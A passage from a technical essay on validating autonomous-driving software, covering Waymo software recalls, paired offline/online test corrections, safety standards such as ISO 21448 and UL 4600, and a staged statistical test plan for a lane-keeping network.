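A low average crash rate does not rule out a specific fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing with the US road-safety regulator. Waymo changed its operations the same day and reported a recall on 1 May. In its letter confirming the recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the software could slow the car and then drive it into standing water, and that the recall affected up to 3,791 vehicles.

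By the end of March, Waymo's fleet had already driven more than 220 million miles, but neither that driving nor the company's earlier tests had prevented the fault from reaching cars in service. A high mileage total is weak evidence of how a car handles deep water if it has rarely encountered any.

Repairs also need testing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all affected cars had already received the corrected software. The faulty version could have passed a test that checked only whether the car stopped.

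In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether this correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The correction may still have had some effect, since the fleet may have met more buses or people may have reported incidents more often.

A similar sequence occurred with closed roads. NHTSA confirmed that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because the software could let them enter closed freeway construction zones. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), the corrective update began on 16 June. In November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, attributes this recall to cars entering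 closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second freeway fault may differ from the first, but the June update had not ended failures of this general kind.

### Correcting an offline score with paired tests

A small number of online runs can correct the score from a much larger number of offline runs. The developer draws n scenarios at random and tests the network on each both online and offline, and tests it on k further scenarios offline only. In the simplest version, the developer adds the average online-minus-offline difference from the n scenarios to the average offline score from the k others.

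In the invented example from the first section, 85 of 100 scenarios passed offline and 65 passed online. If 88% of 10,000 further recordings pass offline, subtracting this 20-point gap gives a corrected estimate of 68%. This removes the bias, but the estimate is no more precise than the online result alone. Its standard error is 5.1 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the 100 online runs, because the offline and online verdicts differed in 30 of the 100 scenarios, which makes the size of the gap uncertain.

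Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe a better version that gives the offline results a weight β:

estimate = online average in the pairs + β × (offline average in the others − offline average in the pairs)

Setting β = 1 gives the simple correction. The best β depends on how strongly the two results vary together. Here it is 0.37, so the estimate is 65 + 0.37 × 3 ≈ 66%, with a standard error of 4.6 points.

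If r is the correlation between the offline and online results across scenarios, the share of the variance that remains is

1 − r² × k/(k + n)

When offline results are abundant, the share of online runs still needed for a given precision approaches 1 − r², where r is the correlation between offline and online results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves 25% of the online runs, and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%. In the example, r is only 0.28, which saves about 8%. For the pass/fail verdicts in Ul Haq and colleagues' 270 cases, pooled over the three networks, r is 0.24 and the saving would be about 6%. Developers cannot use correlations from benchmark comparisons here, because those are measured across models, and this calculation needs the correlation across scenarios for one model.

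Luo and colleagues tested the method in nuPlan, using open-loop scores to estimate closed-loop ones. At intersections, with 565 paired scenarios and up to 1,320 others, it reduced the variance by up to 22%. The reduction reached 35% when they first trained a small network to predict the closed-loop score from all the open-loop scores and scene features. The benefit varied by measure. For distance from the human path near long vehicles, 350 closed-loop runs with the correction gave the same precision as 715 without it.

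Simulation predicted real driving better in the team's own data. With 138 paired drives through intersections and 781 additional simulations, the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle fell by 83%. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and the correction had almost no benefit.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to robot arms and needed 20 to 25% fewer trials on real hardware. It also describes a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the correction to tasks that require fine manipulation.

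#### Why the correction fails for rare or new failures

Suppose a network passes every offline test but fails once in 10,000 online runs. A set of 300 paired runs has only a 3% chance of containing one of these failures. The other 97% of the time, the offline and online results agree in every pair, so the correction and the usual standard error are both zero, which makes the result look exact. But the rule for clean records still allows a failure rate of up to 1%, which is 100 times the true rate. Adding a million offline tests would not lower that limit, because they would all pass.

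New kinds of failure are harder still to account for, because the correction contains no information about conditions, such as flooded roads, that appear in neither the recordings nor the paired runs. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages, not the risk of extreme outcomes, and that it assumes all samples come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Test data often overrepresent interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks this assumption unless the developer reweights the data.

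The correction also applies only to one version of the network. An update can change which scenarios pass offline but fail online, so the developer needs new pairs of offline and online results.

### What safety standards require

The main standards require developers to justify their choice of tests. None of the standards discussed below sets a universal number of test miles or a pass mark for steering error.

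ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cars that have no broken parts but meet a situation their design handles badly, such as the flooded road. The standard divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers must test the known hazardous scenarios, show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, and keep watching for new ones in operation. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this kind of process to AI in road vehicles, including the quality of the training and test data.

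UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It also calls for tracking indicators during operation to check whether the argument still holds. If a safety case assumes one lane departure per 10,000 hours and the fleet's actual rate is five, the developer has to revise the argument or the system.

A good result on a test set is only one step in the guidance from the University of York and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). York's guidance, AMLAS, divides the argument for a learned component into six stages, from its role in the system to its deployment. In AMLAS, developers keep the data for final verification separate from development data, and test the component again once it is part of the system. EASA's guidance for machine learning in aircraft requires developers to define the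 conditions in which a model will operate, and to verify the model both after training and after installing it on its final hardware.

According to the reality-gap survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, United Nations guidelines for automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any claim that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, combines virtual tests with physical checks, but its procedure allows the simulated car to have perfect perception. A test with perfect perception would have missed the obstacle failures in the 2025 comparison, because they disappeared when the planner received exact positions.

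### A staged plan for lane keeping

Suppose a developer wants a steering network to keep a car in its lane on marked country roads in daylight, with a driver supervising. One trial is a minute of driving, and a failure occurs when the car strays more than a metre from the centre of the lane. The first target is fewer than one failure in 1,000 trials. The developer writes down the limits before testing so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

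| Stage | Test | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recordings | Average error, average signed error and worst three seconds on unseen drives | All errors within their limits |
| 2. Perturbed starts | Simulated starts half a metre off the line, 3° off course or slightly too fast | The car settles back in its lane every time |
| 3. Random scenarios | Simulated drives that match the intended mix of roads and weather | About 3,690 trials without a failure |
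| 4. Matched runs | 300 drives on a test track and the same drives in the simulator | No drive passes in the simulator and fails on the track |
| 5. Supervised road driving | A trained safety driver on many different roads | 50 hours without a failure |
| 6. Limited release | A small fleet with a runtime monitor and a fallback | Failure rate stays within its limit |

Stage 1 can only reject a network. The signed error and the error over the worst three seconds reveal faults that the average error can hide. Stage 2 tests recovery, but in *LaWanle*, training a network to recover from deliberate pushes did not increase the number of turns it passed when it drove by itself. Stage 3 therefore starts the car normally, so that any errors come from the network's own driving.

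#### When to stop

In normal circumstances, 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a developer whose network fails will repair it and try again. On each attempt, a network that just misses the target has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one such network passes is about 40%.

To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each one after that. An attempt with an allowance of α needs −ln(α)/0.001 clean trials, which is about 3,690 for the first attempt, 4,380 for the second and 5,080 for the third. One failure ends the attempt, and the next attempt uses new scenarios. At half an hour per simulation, the average in Ul Haq and colleagues' study, the first attempt takes about 1,850 hours on one computer,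 or a day and a half on 50.

Even a perfect result in stage 3 applies only to the simulator. After 300 matched drives without a disagreement, up to 1% of drives could still pass in the simulator and fail on the track. The real failure rate could therefore be about 1.1%, more than ten times the target. The matched runs are useful mainly for finding faults in the simulator, and one serious disagreement is reason enough to correct the simulator and return to stage 3.

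Stage 5 provides direct evidence. Its fifty hours contain 3,000 one-minute trials, so a record with no failures supports the 0.1% target. The developer should spread the hours over many roads and days, because neighbouring minutes are not independent. A takeover to keep the car in its lane has to count as a failure. Otherwise, an alert safety driver would make the network look better than it is.

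One failure in 1,000 minutes still means a lane departure about every 17 hours, which is far too often for a car without a supervising driver. Showing that departures happen less than once in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours of driving without one, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars.

During a limited release with that stricter target, the developer could pause if a second failure occurs within the first 3,000 hours. A network that exactly meets the target has only about a 4% chance of triggering this rule. The developer should stop the release immediately after a single dangerous failure, such as crossing into oncoming traffic.

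#### After an update

A new version still needs to go through these stages even if its offline score improves. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a standard round of further training raised a planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The training rewarded the quality of each whole plan, although the car follows only the beginning of a plan before making a new one. A slight speed error at the beginning hardly affected the reward, but the car repeated it with every new plan.

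After retraining the steering network, the developer should repeat the first three stages, adding every earlier failure to the tests, and collect new matched runs. It helps to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, because only the scenarios where their verdicts differ show which is better. Suppose the verdicts differ in 15 of 1,000 scenarios, and the new version fails in 12 of those. If both versions were equally good, the new one would fail in 12 or more of the 15 only about 2% of the time, so the developer should hold back the update even if its average steering error has improved.

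If the new version passes, it should go to a few cars first, and its operating record starts at zero. Researchers don't yet know how much of the older evidence a developer can safely reuse after a smaller change, such as a new camera driver. The reality-gap survey proposes comparing partial and full re-testing after controlled changes, and counting how many physical tests partial re-testing saves and how many failures it misses.
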